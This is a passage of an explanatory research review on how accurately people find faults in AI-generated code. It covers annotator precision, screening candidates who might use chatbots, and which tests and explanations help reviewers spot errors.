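There are two reasons to expect worse results in practice, though. First, Adriano and van der Hoek knew where the faults were when they chose the thresholds, and they picked the values that located the most faults with the fewest false alarms. A developer with new programs wouldn't know this and could easily choose the wrong thresholds. Second, the top-two rule flags something in every method, even a correct one. That is fine when a failing test has already proved that there is a fault to locate, but if annotators are judging programs that may be correct, the rule will raise false alarms on every correct one.

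A flagged question can also cover several lines, only some of them faulty. Under the top-two rule, a programmer following up the flags would read 43 of the 211 lines, 10 of them faulty and 33 correct. All but two of the 33 were in a passage that contained the fault, so the extra reading came mostly from the breadth of the questions rather than from wrong votes. The amount of extra reading varied a lot between methods, with one correct line flagged in the 78-line method and three in a method of only seven lines.

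The researchers then looked for subsets of the answers that did better, and found 30 that still located all eight faults. Dropping questions about conditionals longer than three lines left the fewest lines to read, with all 10 faulty lines and 24 correct ones flagged. Keeping only workers with a perfect score on the entry test gave the best precision on questions, 94%, but left 51 lines to read, presumably because the passages they correctly flagged were longer. Again, the researchers picked these filters after seeing the results, and with only eight bugs, different filters might work best on another set. Even for the smallest subset, locating a fault cost about $120.

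### Which faults people can locate

Two of the eight methods were faulty because a conditional was missing. These two were among the four with the lowest precision under the top-two rule and had the lowest detection rates under the other two rules. Two methods are weak evidence, but Fry and Weimer (2010), in *A human study of fault localization accuracy*, found the same pattern in 1,830 judgements of textbook Java code by 65 people from universities and industry. Participants were over five times more accurate at locating an extra statement than at locating where one was missing.

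This large gap makes sense, because readers can see and question a superfluous statement, but to notice a missing one they have to know what a complete program would contain. This is a problem for annotators of generated code, which often fails to handle corner cases.

Accuracy also depends on the surrounding code. Fry and Weimer's participants were more than three times as accurate in code that handled arrays (numbered lists) as in code that handled trees (where each item can branch into several others), regardless of the type of fault. A detection rate from a study of simple loops therefore shouldn't be applied to programs with more complicated data.

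Novices can struggle even with errors that a compiler reports. *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis* (Lopez, 2025) analysed the eye movements of 30 students who looked for errors in five short Java programs, with the compiler's error message on the screen. Nearly everyone solved two of the exercises, but only 17 to 20 students solved each of the other three. On those three, the students who failed had looked at much the same parts of the screen as those who succeeded, though a statistical test detected differences in two of the exercises. So some students probably looked near the faulty line but blamed another one, and highlighting the right region would not have been enough for them.

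No study here asked non-experts to mark individual lines in generated code and scored the marks against known faults. The two closest studies asked people to repair the code. A successful repair usually means that the person found the fault, although it is possible to repair code without finding it.

Many of the introductory C students in the study by Pădurean and colleagues edited the faulty code themselves after seeing which test it had failed. When the first faulty program in a session contained a planted bug, 92% of those who edited it got it working before turning back to the model, compared with 63% when the error was the model's own. The planted bugs were small, such as a counter that went up by two for each item, and their median repair changed four characters, compared with 24 for the model's own errors. The comparison also favours the planted bugs because they appeared only in programs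 that the model had first got right. Students could run the program after each change, so some may have reached the right line by trial and error.

People succeeded less often with harder programs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java projects with 12 bugs produced by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Participants had 20 minutes per project and could run the code, use a debugger and ask Copilot for help. Those who knew that an AI had written the code fixed 58% of the bugs on average, compared with 45% for those who did not know. This suggests that knowing an AI wrote the code helps people find faults, a question that Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study left open. The result is tentative because each group had only 14 people and the p-value was 0.04.

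In one of the Copilot bugs, a constructor (the code that sets up a new object) gave a lion feathers. Someone who knows very little Java could question that line. But some participants found generated code so tangled that they deleted whole sections and wrote their own. They fixed the bug without deciding which line was wrong, so the repair rate probably overstates how well they could have labelled lines.

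Program size is a further obstacle, and the ability to locate a fault in a 20-line function is weak evidence of the ability to do so in a large program. In a pilot for the study *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017), five graduate students who considered themselves advanced or expert in C tackled real bugs in `find` and `grep`, two standard C programs of 17,000 and 19,000 lines. In seven hours of work they submitted five repairs between them, whereas a professional in the main study worked through 27 bugs in 21.5 hours. The students said afterwards that they had overestimated their skill.

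### When there is no single faulty line

All of these scores assume that somebody knows which line is faulty. In the highest-common-factor function from the first section, the faulty line depended on which of two repairs one had in mind, and real bugs are also hard to assign to one line. *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (2021) reports a survey of 102 programmers about a bug they had recently fixed. Only 36.2% had fixed it by changing a single statement.

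In the main study by Böhme and colleagues, eleven professional engineers and one researcher diagnosed the 27 bugs in `find` and `grep` and named the pieces of code needed to explain each one. A typical diagnosis referred to ten statements, and most diagnoses covered several separate stretches of code, often in different functions or files. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one correct repair worked on a different principle from the original developer's. For example, if a program tries to use memory that has not been set up, one engineer may set it up and another may add a check before using it. The two repairs change different lines, so if the answer key is built from one repair, marks on the lines changed by the other would count as false alarms.

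Missing code is a harder case because the fault has no line, so Adriano and van der Hoek had to choose one to stand in for it. They generally used the line where the failure appeared, such as the one that raised the error, but for one method they chose the line that gave a variable its wrong value. Another organiser might reasonably choose the line just before the gap. Annotators who haven't been told the convention will disagree with the answer key and with one another, and nobody will be able to tell those disagreements from mistakes. Missing code can also distort training when the reward is the share of lines judged correct, as in Wong and Tan's method, because a program that lacks a crucial check can receive the full reward if every line it does have is correct.

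Some generated programs take the wrong approach altogether. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) includes the task of counting the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. The correct solution is a short formula, which gives 18 for two-digit numbers. The model InCoder instead wrote a loop that repeatedly divides n by ten and counts the steps. One annotator might mark the loop, another every line, and a third the first line where the approach goes wrong. All three would have correctly judged the program to be wrong, but comparing the lines they marked would make them look unreliable.

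Still, people often agree on which lines explain a bug. For most of the bugs in Böhme and colleagues' study, more than three quarters of the participants independently named the same location as part of the explanation. Typically, between a half and two thirds agreed on the second most commonly named location. On average, ten of the twelve participants gave essentially the same account of what went wrong, and those who disagreed were less confident.

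The faulty line may be even easier to find in short generated programs. In *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding* (2025), two annotators practiced on ten examples for half an hour, then inspected incorrect programs that models had written for standard benchmarks. In the step that involved finding the wrong line, their agreement was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this agreement to the incorrect line usually being obvious.

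So competent people tend to agree on the main faulty lines but differ on which surrounding lines to include. This favours an answer key that accepts any of several lines over one that accepts only one. But the people in both studies knew the program was wrong before they started looking. Two novices could also agree on the wrong line, so a high kappa would not show that they had found the fault.

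### Why most marks can be wrong

Even with a perfect answer key, most of the lines an annotator marks as faulty can be wrong, because good lines far outnumber faulty ones. In a 30-line program with one faulty line, an annotator who catches 70% of faulty lines and wrongly marks 10% of good lines would average 0.7 correct marks and 2.9 false alarms. Only about one in five marks would be right.

In general, for a program of $n$ lines with one fault, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$ for each correct line, the expected share of correct marks is

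$$\text{precision} = \frac{d}{d + (n-1)f}$$

The same annotator would be right less often on longer programs, with 44% of marks correct on a ten-line program and under 7% on a hundred-line one. If half of the 30-line programs contained no fault, about one mark in ten would be correct.

The formula also shows that reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct marks more than catching more faults would. If an annotator caught every fault but raised as many false alarms as before, only about one mark in four would be correct. An annotator who caught no more faults than before could get half the marks right by leaving nearly 98% of good lines unmarked.

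Adriano and van der Hoek's workers had an easier job in this respect, because about one in five of their questions covered a fault, although only one line in 21 was faulty. Asking about passages rather than single lines makes a "yes" more likely to be right, but the flagged passages also contain many correct lines.

For training, the damage depends on how the developer uses the marks. Suppose the reward is the share of lines that a single annotator leaves unmarked. The faulty 30-line program would score 0.88 on average, and a correct program of the same length would score 0.90. If the annotator's mistakes on different lines are independent, a program's score typically varies by about 0.05 from one labelling to the next, more than twice the difference between the two programs. A flawless annotator would widen that difference only to 0.03, because 29 of the 30 lines in the faulty program are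 correct.

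## How much programming skill does the task need, and how can it be tested?

Someone who has never programmed can judge a program if given a plain-language description of it. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, by Virk and Liu, tested how well this works with ten people in marketing, sales and business development. All ten had a degree and used marketing data at least monthly, and none had worked in programming or data science.

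### People who cannot read code

The participants judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures from a fictional TV company. The language model Llama 3.1 had written and run the code for each analysis, then described its methods and results. Virk and Liu corrected the descriptions where they didn't match the code, and didn't show participants the code. They didn't add any errors, because each analysis already had at least one flaw. Participants listed any shortcomings they saw.

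The study encouraged participants to be suspicious. Each task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate the method in their own words before judging it. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay.

Even so, participants did not catch any flaw consistently. In a pricing task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten people noticed. Many flaws were found by only one person, and nobody found some that could lead to a bad business decision. The paper gives no overall detection rate, but participants reported 79 flaws in total, or about one per person per task.

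Knowledge of marketing helped less than one might hope. When the model had to explain why sales peaked on certain dates, it ignored holidays and seasons, and most participants let this pass. In another task it never considered raising advertising or any other factor above its past maximum, and all ten missed that. About a third of the flaws they did report involved marketing content, while 72% involved technical content and 41% needed neither kind of expertise. (The categories overlap. The percentages also can't all be shares of 79, but they fit 54, which may be the number of distinct flaws.)

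Missing steps were harder to spot than wrong ones, as they were for Fry and Weimer's readers. Some objections were mistaken. For example, one manager wanted to use more of the data to test the sales model than to train it, the reverse of normal practice.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu showed 18 other people the methods as clearly separated steps, and for half of the tasks added two alternatives to each step. Eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw when they saw only the steps, but only four of nine did when they also saw the alternatives. On other tasks the alternatives seemed to help. Some participants could tell that an alternative was better than the model's choice and others could not, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the difference.

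These results cover only errors of approach. A description of the method won't reveal a call to a nonexistent function, for instance, so an annotator who can't read code can't find that error without running the program. The surveys also can't show how often people who can't read code would reject a sound analysis, because every analysis had flaws.

### Beginners who comment on code

In *INTELLIEXPLAIN*, Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024) studied slightly more experienced people, 20 undergraduates who were still beginners. All but one had taken an introductory Python course, and 18 had no experience of SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each student worked on ten SQL and ten Python exercises, with five minutes per exercise. The researchers chose exercises that GPT-3.5 had got wrong at the first attempt, so the students always started from a faulty program.

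Half of the students used an ordinary chat with GPT-3.5. They saw sample records from the database or, for Python, test inputs with the expected outputs, but not the result of running the code. They suggested a correction in 52% of the SQL conversations and 66% of the Python ones. Only 38% of the SQL suggestions and 42% of the Python ones were accurate. These figures imply an accurate correction in very roughly one conversation in five, although the paper does not calculate that number.

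| Kind of feedback | Frequency (SQL) | Frequency (Python) | Accurate (SQL) | Accurate (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the error or how to fix it | 71% | 67% | 43% | 43% |
| Rephrases the original question | 9% | 4% | 0% | 1 of 3 |
| Gives an input and its correct output | 2% | 15% | Not scored | Not scored |
| Pastes the code back for the model to debug | 25% | 21% | Not scored | Not scored |

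The first kind is closest to a written critique, and the good examples needed little programming knowledge. One exercise asked for the number of countries where Spanish is the predominant language, but the model's query used official languages. A student objected that official languages are not necessarily predominant. Given accurate comments of this kind, GPT-3.5 repaired the program 94% of the time in Python and 60% in SQL. But only 28% of the accurate Python comments covered every error in the program, so a developer who treated them as complete lists would be training on data that leaves out many errors.

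Students who gave an input and its correct output had noticed a failure, or at least knew what the program should do, but they didn't say where the fault was. Their feedback rarely helped the model, which repaired the Python program in one case out of eight.

The other ten students saw a short plain-language account of each program and the results of running it. Their suggestions were accurate 53% of the time for SQL and 64% for Python. Some students, mostly those who felt able to solve the exercise themselves, dictated a whole solution step by step. Only 36% of these solutions were accurate for Python, so the students' confidence was a poor sign of quality. Kaufman and Murali also found overconfidence among working programmers.

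A current model would get most of these exercises right, and its errors on other tasks are probably harder for a beginner to spot. The accuracy figures therefore probably overstate how well beginners would do at annotation today.

### Does experience predict who finds faults?

Some training clearly helps, but among people who can already program, years of experience are a weak predictor of performance. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) reviews several studies that support this. In one, an aptitude test predicted the results of trainees well but not those of professionals with an average of seven years' experience. The researchers suggested that general skill matters most early in a career and that specialised skills gradually take its place. In another study, years of experience did not correlate with differences in professionals' performance.

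This fits the earlier results for the thirty hired security reviewers and for Adriano and van der Hoek's screened workers, whose profession made little difference on their first questions.

Other studies, however, suggest that reviewers' expertise matters. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites a study by Porter and colleagues in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects a review found, while changes to the review process made almost no difference. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) cites work by Kononenko and colleagues that linked more experienced reviewers to fewer bugs. In a related survey, almost all the Mozilla developers agreed that a reviewer's experience affects review quality.

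Part of the disagreement may come from what "experience" measures. A veteran reviewer on a project usually knows both programming in general and that project's code. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) separates the two. It compares 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were no more likely to catch the defect, and were slightly less likely once the analysis adjusted for other factors. Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file before were more likely to catch it, with an odds ratio of 1.83 (1 would mean no effect).

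This was not an experiment, and busy reviewers may have had less time for each change, as the paper suggests. But which defects they caught also seems to have depended on specific knowledge. The reviews caught 109 of 122 defects in how simultaneous processes coordinate, a difficult subject that these developers evidently knew well. They caught only 9 of 81 failures to check user input, the type of flaw that Braz and colleagues' reviewers often missed.

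For an annotation project, two years with the relevant library may be more useful than ten years of general programming. But the marketing staff's results show that knowing the subject does not replace the ability to read code. An organiser who needs both can look for one person who has both or show each program to two people, one with each skill. The same 2015 review cites a study in which inspectors without computer science degrees found more defects in requirements (written statements of what software should do) than inspectors with them. People from outside programming may therefore be useful for checking the task description, even if they can't check the program.

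### Short screening questions

Organisers can't rely on candidates' own accounts of their programming skill. *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2026) gives several examples. A professional recruitment service supplied 129 people as programmers for one study, and 96 of them failed a programming test. In another study, a recruitment platform provided 260 people who said they knew Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, but only 55 passed all seven screening questions.

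The best-known screening questions come from *Designing and Evaluating Screening Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (Danilova et al., 2021), which sought questions that programmers could answer quickly and other people would usually get wrong. One question shows a short function that reverses a piece of text and asks what it returns. In the paper's tests, 94% of programmers and 7% of non-programmers got it right. An easier question asks for the name of the function's parameter (its input), and 100% of programmers and 13% of non-programmers got it right.

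Questions like these can reject genuine developers. Ryan and colleagues put both of them in an unpaid survey of 1,048 developers, along with two attention checks, and excluded the 86 people who failed at least one of the four. Three researchers later reread their complete answers, and at least two of the three judged 74 of the 86 to be genuine developers. Some worked in Python or SQL and may not have known the C-like notation. The function printed in the survey paper also has a bug. Its loop runs through twelve positions in an eleven-character text, so a strict reader could object to the expected answer.

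An annotation project may be right to turn away someone who misreads a simple loop, even though a survey of developers needs to include weak programmers as well as strong ones. The project has no reason to turn people away for not knowing a particular notation, and it can avoid doing so by writing its screening questions in the language of the programs they will judge.

Time limits make it harder to look up answers to screening questions. *Testing Time Limits in Screener Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2022), a follow-up study, found that time-limited questions could be quicker and still reliable. In a trial, searching Google did not help 24 non-programmers who were working against a countdown.

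### Candidates with a chatbot

The time limits stopped working when ChatGPT arrived. *ChatGPT-Resistant Screening Instrument for Identifying Non-Programmers* (Serafini, Otto and colleagues, 2024) estimated how long someone cheating would need to type each of the six recommended questions into ChatGPT, wait for the reply and choose an answer. The estimates ranged from 23 to 60 seconds per question, all within the limits.

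Serafini and colleagues then tested 28 new questions on 51 programmers and 70 non-programmers, and asked about half of each group to use ChatGPT. Many questions showed a picture of a programming concept for a few seconds before the question appeared, which left little time to describe the picture to a chatbot. The six questions they recommend all use pictures. On average, programmers without ChatGPT answered 94% of these six correctly, and non-programmers with ChatGPT answered 26% correctly.

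The recommended pass mark is five out of six. If a candidate answers each question correctly with probability $p$, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 6p^5(1-p) + p^6$$

This gives 95% for programmers and 0.5% for non-programmers, which matches the rates in the paper. But the formula assumes that everyone in a group is equally able and that each person's answers are independent of one another. Some people in the non-programmer group probably knew a little programming, since six of the non-programmers with ChatGPT got more than half of the 28 questions right. People like that would pass far more often than 0.5% of the time.

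Passing is also weak evidence that someone can find a fault, because the pictures test whether a candidate recognises things like a queue or a programming website. One question that Serafini and colleagues did not recommend was much closer to error annotation. It asked what problem a marked piece of code would cause, and 77% of programmers and 24% of non-programmers chose the right answer from eight options within a minute. The question was a poor way to identify programmers because it rejected almost a quarter of them, but an annotation project may be right to reject those people.

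*Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts* (Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that candidates can now use ChatGPT to get past the pictures, which had worked against chatbots for a while. In a new study with 74 people, questions that gave the key information in spoken form, under a strict time limit, still kept out non-programmers who used ChatGPT, though spoken questions may not stay effective any longer than the pictures did.

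Untimed questions about code do almost nothing to screen out people who can't program, because chatbots can answer most of them. In 2025, Ryan and colleagues pasted Danilova and colleagues' six questions into five free chatbots. All five chatbots answered five of the questions correctly, and three also answered the sixth, which involved reversed text. The chatbots failed a separate question that asked what a short Node.js program would print, but anyone could find the answer by running the program on a website.

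Written answers are a little harder to fake. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) favours questions about realistic tasks that candidates answer in their own words. But a chatbot can easily disguise its style. When Ryan and colleagues asked Claude to make a technical answer sound casual, ChatGPT classified the result as probably written by a human.

### Trial tasks with known faults

The most direct test is to have candidates judge programs whose faults the organiser already knows. Wen and colleagues selected their students this way, and even the simpler Mechanical Turk entry test helped to identify the more precise workers. The test should include correct programs too, because otherwise a candidate could pass by rejecting everything. If the job is to mark faulty lines, the organiser should score the marked lines as well as the verdict on each program.

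Short trials are unreliable. If half of the trial programs are wrong, a candidate whose verdicts are right 70% of the time will pass a ten-program trial with a pass mark of seven 65% of the time, and one who guesses will pass 17% of the time. With forty programs and a pass mark of 25, they pass about 89% and 8% of the time. At Wen and colleagues' ten minutes per program, forty programs would take nearly seven hours, which makes sense only for people who will do a lot of work afterwards. An organiser can instead hire people after a short trial and keep testing them during the work with questions whose answers are known.

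Chatbots undermine these trials more than the simple questions, because current models find faults in short programs far more reliably than most candidates can. A candidate who scores well at home without supervision could therefore have used a chatbot. Wen and colleagues blocked copying, which slows cheating, but candidates can still photograph the screen with a phone.

Ryan and colleagues assess several methods for testing technical skill and rate only video interviews as secure against chatbots, automated respondents and organised survey fraud. They consider interviews impractical for anonymous surveys, but someone who will label code for weeks can reasonably spend twenty minutes on a call, explaining where an unfamiliar program goes wrong and answering questions about it. Interviews can also catch people whom other tests miss. In one study that Ryan and colleagues cite, researchers interviewed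 eight people who had passed the screening tests and had to discard six of the interviews.

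## Which descriptions, tests and explanations help annotators find errors?

The best-supported aid to show annotators alongside the code is a concrete input with an output to approve or reject. Plain-language explanations didn't help in the largest experiment, though they are easy to generate with a model.

### The task description

None of the studies here measures how changing only the task description affects the number of errors people find. But a description can leave open whether a program is correct. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected about 200 failures each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 148 difficult Python tasks. More than a third of the failures occurred because the description left a gap and the model filled it in a way the user didn't want. For example, a program might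 drop records that the user expected to keep, or return a default value where the user wanted an error.

Some tests check requirements that the description never mentions, and an annotator working from that description has no good reason to reject a program that fails only those tests. In one task, the program had to delete JavaScript files with "jquery" in their names and record them in a log file. The benchmark's tests also required a particular Python logging function, which the description didn't mention. If an annotator approved a program that kept the log some other way, the tests would make this a false approval, even though it was a sensible judgement given the description.

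Adding one phrase is often enough to settle what a description leaves open. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) discusses an exercise about text in which underscores join sequences of lowercase letters. The original wording leaves unclear whether `aa_bb_cc` qualifies, but the hidden tests reject it. For their study, the researchers used a description that specifies two sequences and a single underscore.

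### Outputs to approve or reject

Fakhoury and colleagues tested whether examples help people judge code. Their 15 participants were mostly doctoral students, and all but one had at least three years of Python experience. In each of three exercises, they had up to 15 minutes to pick the correct program from a list or say that none was correct. The full list held one correct program and four wrong ones from GPT-3.5. Participants could always run the code, but their task before seeing the list varied.

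| First step | Correct answers | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Approve or reject the outputs shown for two inputs | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Write the outputs for two inputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not.

Part of the gain came from the software, which removed every program that disagreed with the participant's answers. Participants who answered correctly had three or four programs left. Random guessing would succeed 25% to 33% of the time with this shorter list, up from 20%, so the shorter list probably accounts for only some of the improvement.

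An annotation project could use the same method. If an annotator confirms that `hcf(12, 8)` should return 4, software can mark every program that returns something else as wrong. The annotator doesn't have to read any code, so this is one of the few forms of the task that suits people who can't program. But it doesn't show where in the program the fault is.

However, one wrong answer can mislabel many programs. One exercise asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that output approved it. Half of those who had to write the output themselves put 3, and the software then removed the correct program from their list. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a 3 if the software had suggested it. In another exercise, everyone rejected the two wrong outputs that the software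 suggested, but those errors were easier to see. For example, one output treated `Hello_world` as all lowercase.

The choice of input matters too. The students in Wen and colleagues' study wrote their own tests, and wrong programs often passed them. Fakhoury and colleagues' system instead runs the model's candidate programs on many inputs and looks for disagreement. It scores each test by how evenly it divides the programs:

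$$s = \frac{\text{size of the smaller group}}{\text{size of the larger group}}$$

where one group passes the test and the other fails it. Suppose a model has written the highest-common-factor function five times, three times correctly and twice with the fault from the first section. All five programs return 7 for `hcf(7, 0)`, so that test scores 0 and is a waste of the annotator's time. The test that `hcf(12, 8)` returns 4 scores two thirds, and the annotator's answer separates the good programs from the bad ones. The method can't reveal a mistake that all the programs share.

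Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a correct reference program replaced the human and gave perfect answers to such questions. With at most five answers per task, the share of tasks where a model's top-ranked program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average across four models.

An organiser who already has a reference program can therefore get these answers without paying an annotator. It is unclear whether people also find more errors when they can read a reference program, because none of the studies here compared participants who had one with participants who did not. Showing one could easily cause false alarms, since two correct programs for the same task can look very different and an annotator may mark the differences as errors.

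A failing test also helps by proving that something is wrong, so the annotator only has to find out where. Adriano and van der Hoek's workers always had a failing test, so we can't tell from the results how much it helped.

### Watching the program run

Letting annotators run the code helps only if they do so and look at the right values. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied an editor that displays the values of variables beside each line and updates them whenever the code changes. For the highest-common-factor function, it would show much the same information as the table of `a`, `b` and `c` in the first section, so a reader could see the 8 disappear at line 4.

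Fifteen students and two professional engineers took part. Eight had the live display, and the other nine had to press a button to run the code and add their own print commands to see intermediate values. Everyone got two tasks, with five suggested programs and ten minutes for each. In the first task, the program had to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a text and settle ties alphabetically. All five suggestions were wrong. The second task involved calculating statistics about dogs with the Python library pandas, and two of the five suggestions were correct.

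Three people accepted a wrong program in the letter task, and three ran out of time in the dog task before reaching a verdict. All six failures were in the group without the display, but with so few failures this is weak evidence that the display helped. If chance alone had decided who failed, all three failures in a task would have fallen in the same group about 21% of the time.

How people found the error is more informative than the failure count. Two pairs of letters were equally frequent in the text supplied with the letter task, but the final output showed only one, which looked plausible. Five of the eight people with the display noticed the tie from the counts inside the program. Only one person in the other group found the problem that way. Of the three who accepted a wrong program, one never ran it, and the other two each tried a single suggestion on the supplied text.

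However, the error was visible because the researchers had chosen the input, a text with a tie. Live values for `hcf(7, 0)`, by contrast, would look fine. An organiser who provides such a display should also provide inputs likely to expose errors.

One of the three people who accepted a wrong program cited its comments as a key reason. According to its opening comment, the program broke ties alphabetically, but it didn't.

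### Explanations that did not help

Comments can make code more persuasive without making it easier to check. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), 173 programmers solved an exercise and could then revise their answer using a solution from ChatGPT. They adopted more of the solution when it had comments, whatever their level of expertise. All the solutions were correct, but comments could well lead programmers to adopt more of a wrong solution too.

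Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge correctness. Two thirds of their 86 Python programmers were professional developers. Each item contained a short function, its description and a model-written assertion about the function's result. Participants had to assume that the function was correct and judge only the assertion. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error on at least one result that fitted the description. The researchers used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion, and gave every participant ten items.

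Participants were 74% accurate on correct assertions and 49% accurate on incorrect ones, but they were about equally confident in both cases. They spent 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they missed one. Neither general programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy.

The widest gap was for a function called `common`, which takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. With shorter variable names, its incorrect assertion reads:

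```
assert result == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and result.count(v) == 1])
```

Only 10% of participants caught the error, while 92% recognised the function's correct assertion. The error is easy to miss because part of the incorrect assertion seems to match each requirement in the description. `sorted` covers the order, `v in b` covers the shared elements, and `count(v) == 1` looks like a check for duplicates. But `count(v) == 1` counts copies in the result, which never has duplicates, rather than in `a`, which can. If `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4], the correct result is [1]. The assertion collects both 1s from `a`, compares [1] with [1, 1], and rejects the correct result.

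The two examples in the function's description don't expose the error, because neither has a duplicate in the first list and so the assertion passes both. Swapping the lists in the first example would have exposed it, since the original second list contains 5 twice. *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses almost the same exercise to illustrate the value of a well-chosen test. In its version, rejecting a single output settles whether the result may contain duplicates.

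Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten more people to think aloud as they judged assertions. In 31 of 50 cases, they read the description or comment first and then checked the code against it. Many compared the requirements one by one. This worked well for the function `any_int`, whose incorrect assertion left out the requirement that all the inputs be whole numbers. In the main experiment, 75% caught that error. Fry and Weimer found that missing code was much harder to locate than superfluous code, but a description that states every requirement may make missing code easier to notice, because readers can check for each requirement in turn. This method fails when the code for a requirement is present but does the wrong thing, as in `common`.

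To test explanations, the researchers gave some items no comment and others a comment that claimed exactly what the assertion did, more, less, or both more and less. Even exact comments did not make participants significantly more accurate. Participants also took longer on items with an exact comment, averaging about 115 seconds compared with 94 seconds on items with no comment.

Participants were less accurate with comments that claimed too little than with exact comments (odds ratio 0.58). Someone who is right 67% of the time with exact comments would drop to about 54%. Participants were still more confident with these comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). The evidence for the drop in accuracy is modest (p = 0.037) and covers only comments that leave something out, so it may not apply to other kinds of poor explanation.

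The experiment may understate how much explanations help annotators of whole programs. An assertion is a single dense line, so a comment on it saves little reading, but an explanation of a 60-line program could save a lot, particularly for someone who reads code slowly. However, most participants were professionals, and non-experts may be less able to notice when a comment and the code disagree.

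### Explanations that did

*Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding* describes a system that adds a model-written comment to each statement. When a comment doesn't match the task, the user edits it, and a model rewrites the code from that point on. In one example, the task is to add up the binary digits of a number, but a comment describes only converting the number to a string (text). A user who doesn't know what `str(N)` does could still see that the conversion to binary is missing.

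Twelve people, ten of them professional developers, tried this system and two others on different tasks, with 20 minutes per task. Ten produced a correct program with the editable comments, eight with GitHub Copilot, and three with a tool that builds a program through successive instructions. The difference between ten and eight could easily be chance. One of the two least experienced participants succeeded with the comments, the same number as with Copilot.

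*Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding* found that, in a sample of 385 comments, 16% contained wrong information and another 12% left something out. Yet most participants wrote no tests while they worked and relied on the comments to understand the code. This is risky because a comment that describes what the code should do, rather than what it does, can hide the error.

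Yuan and colleagues propose verifiable literate programming, which reduces this risk by deriving the explanation from the code. Software translates most Python statements into English by fixed rules, so a loop over documents becomes a sentence beginning "For each document". A language model fills in short phrases only where the rules would produce unreadable text, mainly for library calls. A model then compares the explanation with the task description and generates questions for the user about possible mismatches. For example, if the description says to combine two scores but doesn't say how, and the explanation gives the formula (A + B)/2, the user has to say whether the formula is right.

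Before the system was built, two experienced programmers checked whether the collected failures would be recognisable in such an account. They judged that about 82% would be, most of them from just the faulty line and a few lines around it. The rest mostly involved details of Python libraries. The programmers could see the tests and error messages, so the figure is an upper limit on what a non-expert could spot.

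Most of the evidence for the full system comes from simulated users. A language model that had the correct program answered the system's questions, and the share of tasks solved rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and benchmark. Yuan and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, half of whom had little programming experience. The participants used four methods on eight tasks that the model had initially got wrong, so each method had only 16 attempts. The new method improved the code with real users too, and they rated it the most helpful for finding problems, but it slowed them down on short tasks.

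The questions seem to matter at least as much as the faithful account. When the researchers removed the step that links each part of the description to the matching lines of the account, success with a simulated user fell from 92% to 72% on a set of hard tasks. But between a third and a half of the questions concerned code that needed no change, so annotators who took each question as a sign of an error would raise many false alarms. They face the same risk with AI critiques that name possible bugs.

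Explanations can also report what happened when the program ran. In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023), a model proposes a cause for a bug, tests it in a debugger and includes the observed values in its explanation. Fourteen students and six developers judged whether proposed repairs were correct. They saw the failing test for every repair and an explanation for half of them. Accuracy was higher with the explanation for five of the six real bugs, but for only two of the six artificial ones. For one artificial bug, accuracy fell because people accepted faulty reasoning without much scrutiny. Each comparison is between roughly five people with the explanation and five without, so the overall pattern deserves more weight than any single case.

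### What separates the two groups

Deriving an explanation from the code is not enough to make it helpful. The exact comments in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment were equivalent to the assertions and still did not help. Those comments restated everything at once, so the reader still had to find the one clause that mattered. The more successful aids give the reader something small to check, such as a count that reveals a tie, a comment that mentions text where the task needs binary digits, or a question about one formula.

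Santos and Becker (2024) found similar results for compiler errors in *Not the Silver Bullet*. They asked 106 first-year students to repair six C programs that would not compile. GPT-4's explanations had no major inaccuracies and included the corrected program, but students repaired only one program faster with them than with the compiler's own message, and repaired another more slowly. Short human-written messages that named the error, quoted the relevant code and gave a hint led to faster repairs than GPT-4's explanations on four of the six programs. Students eventually repaired nearly everything, so the study measures repair speed rather than how many errors they found.

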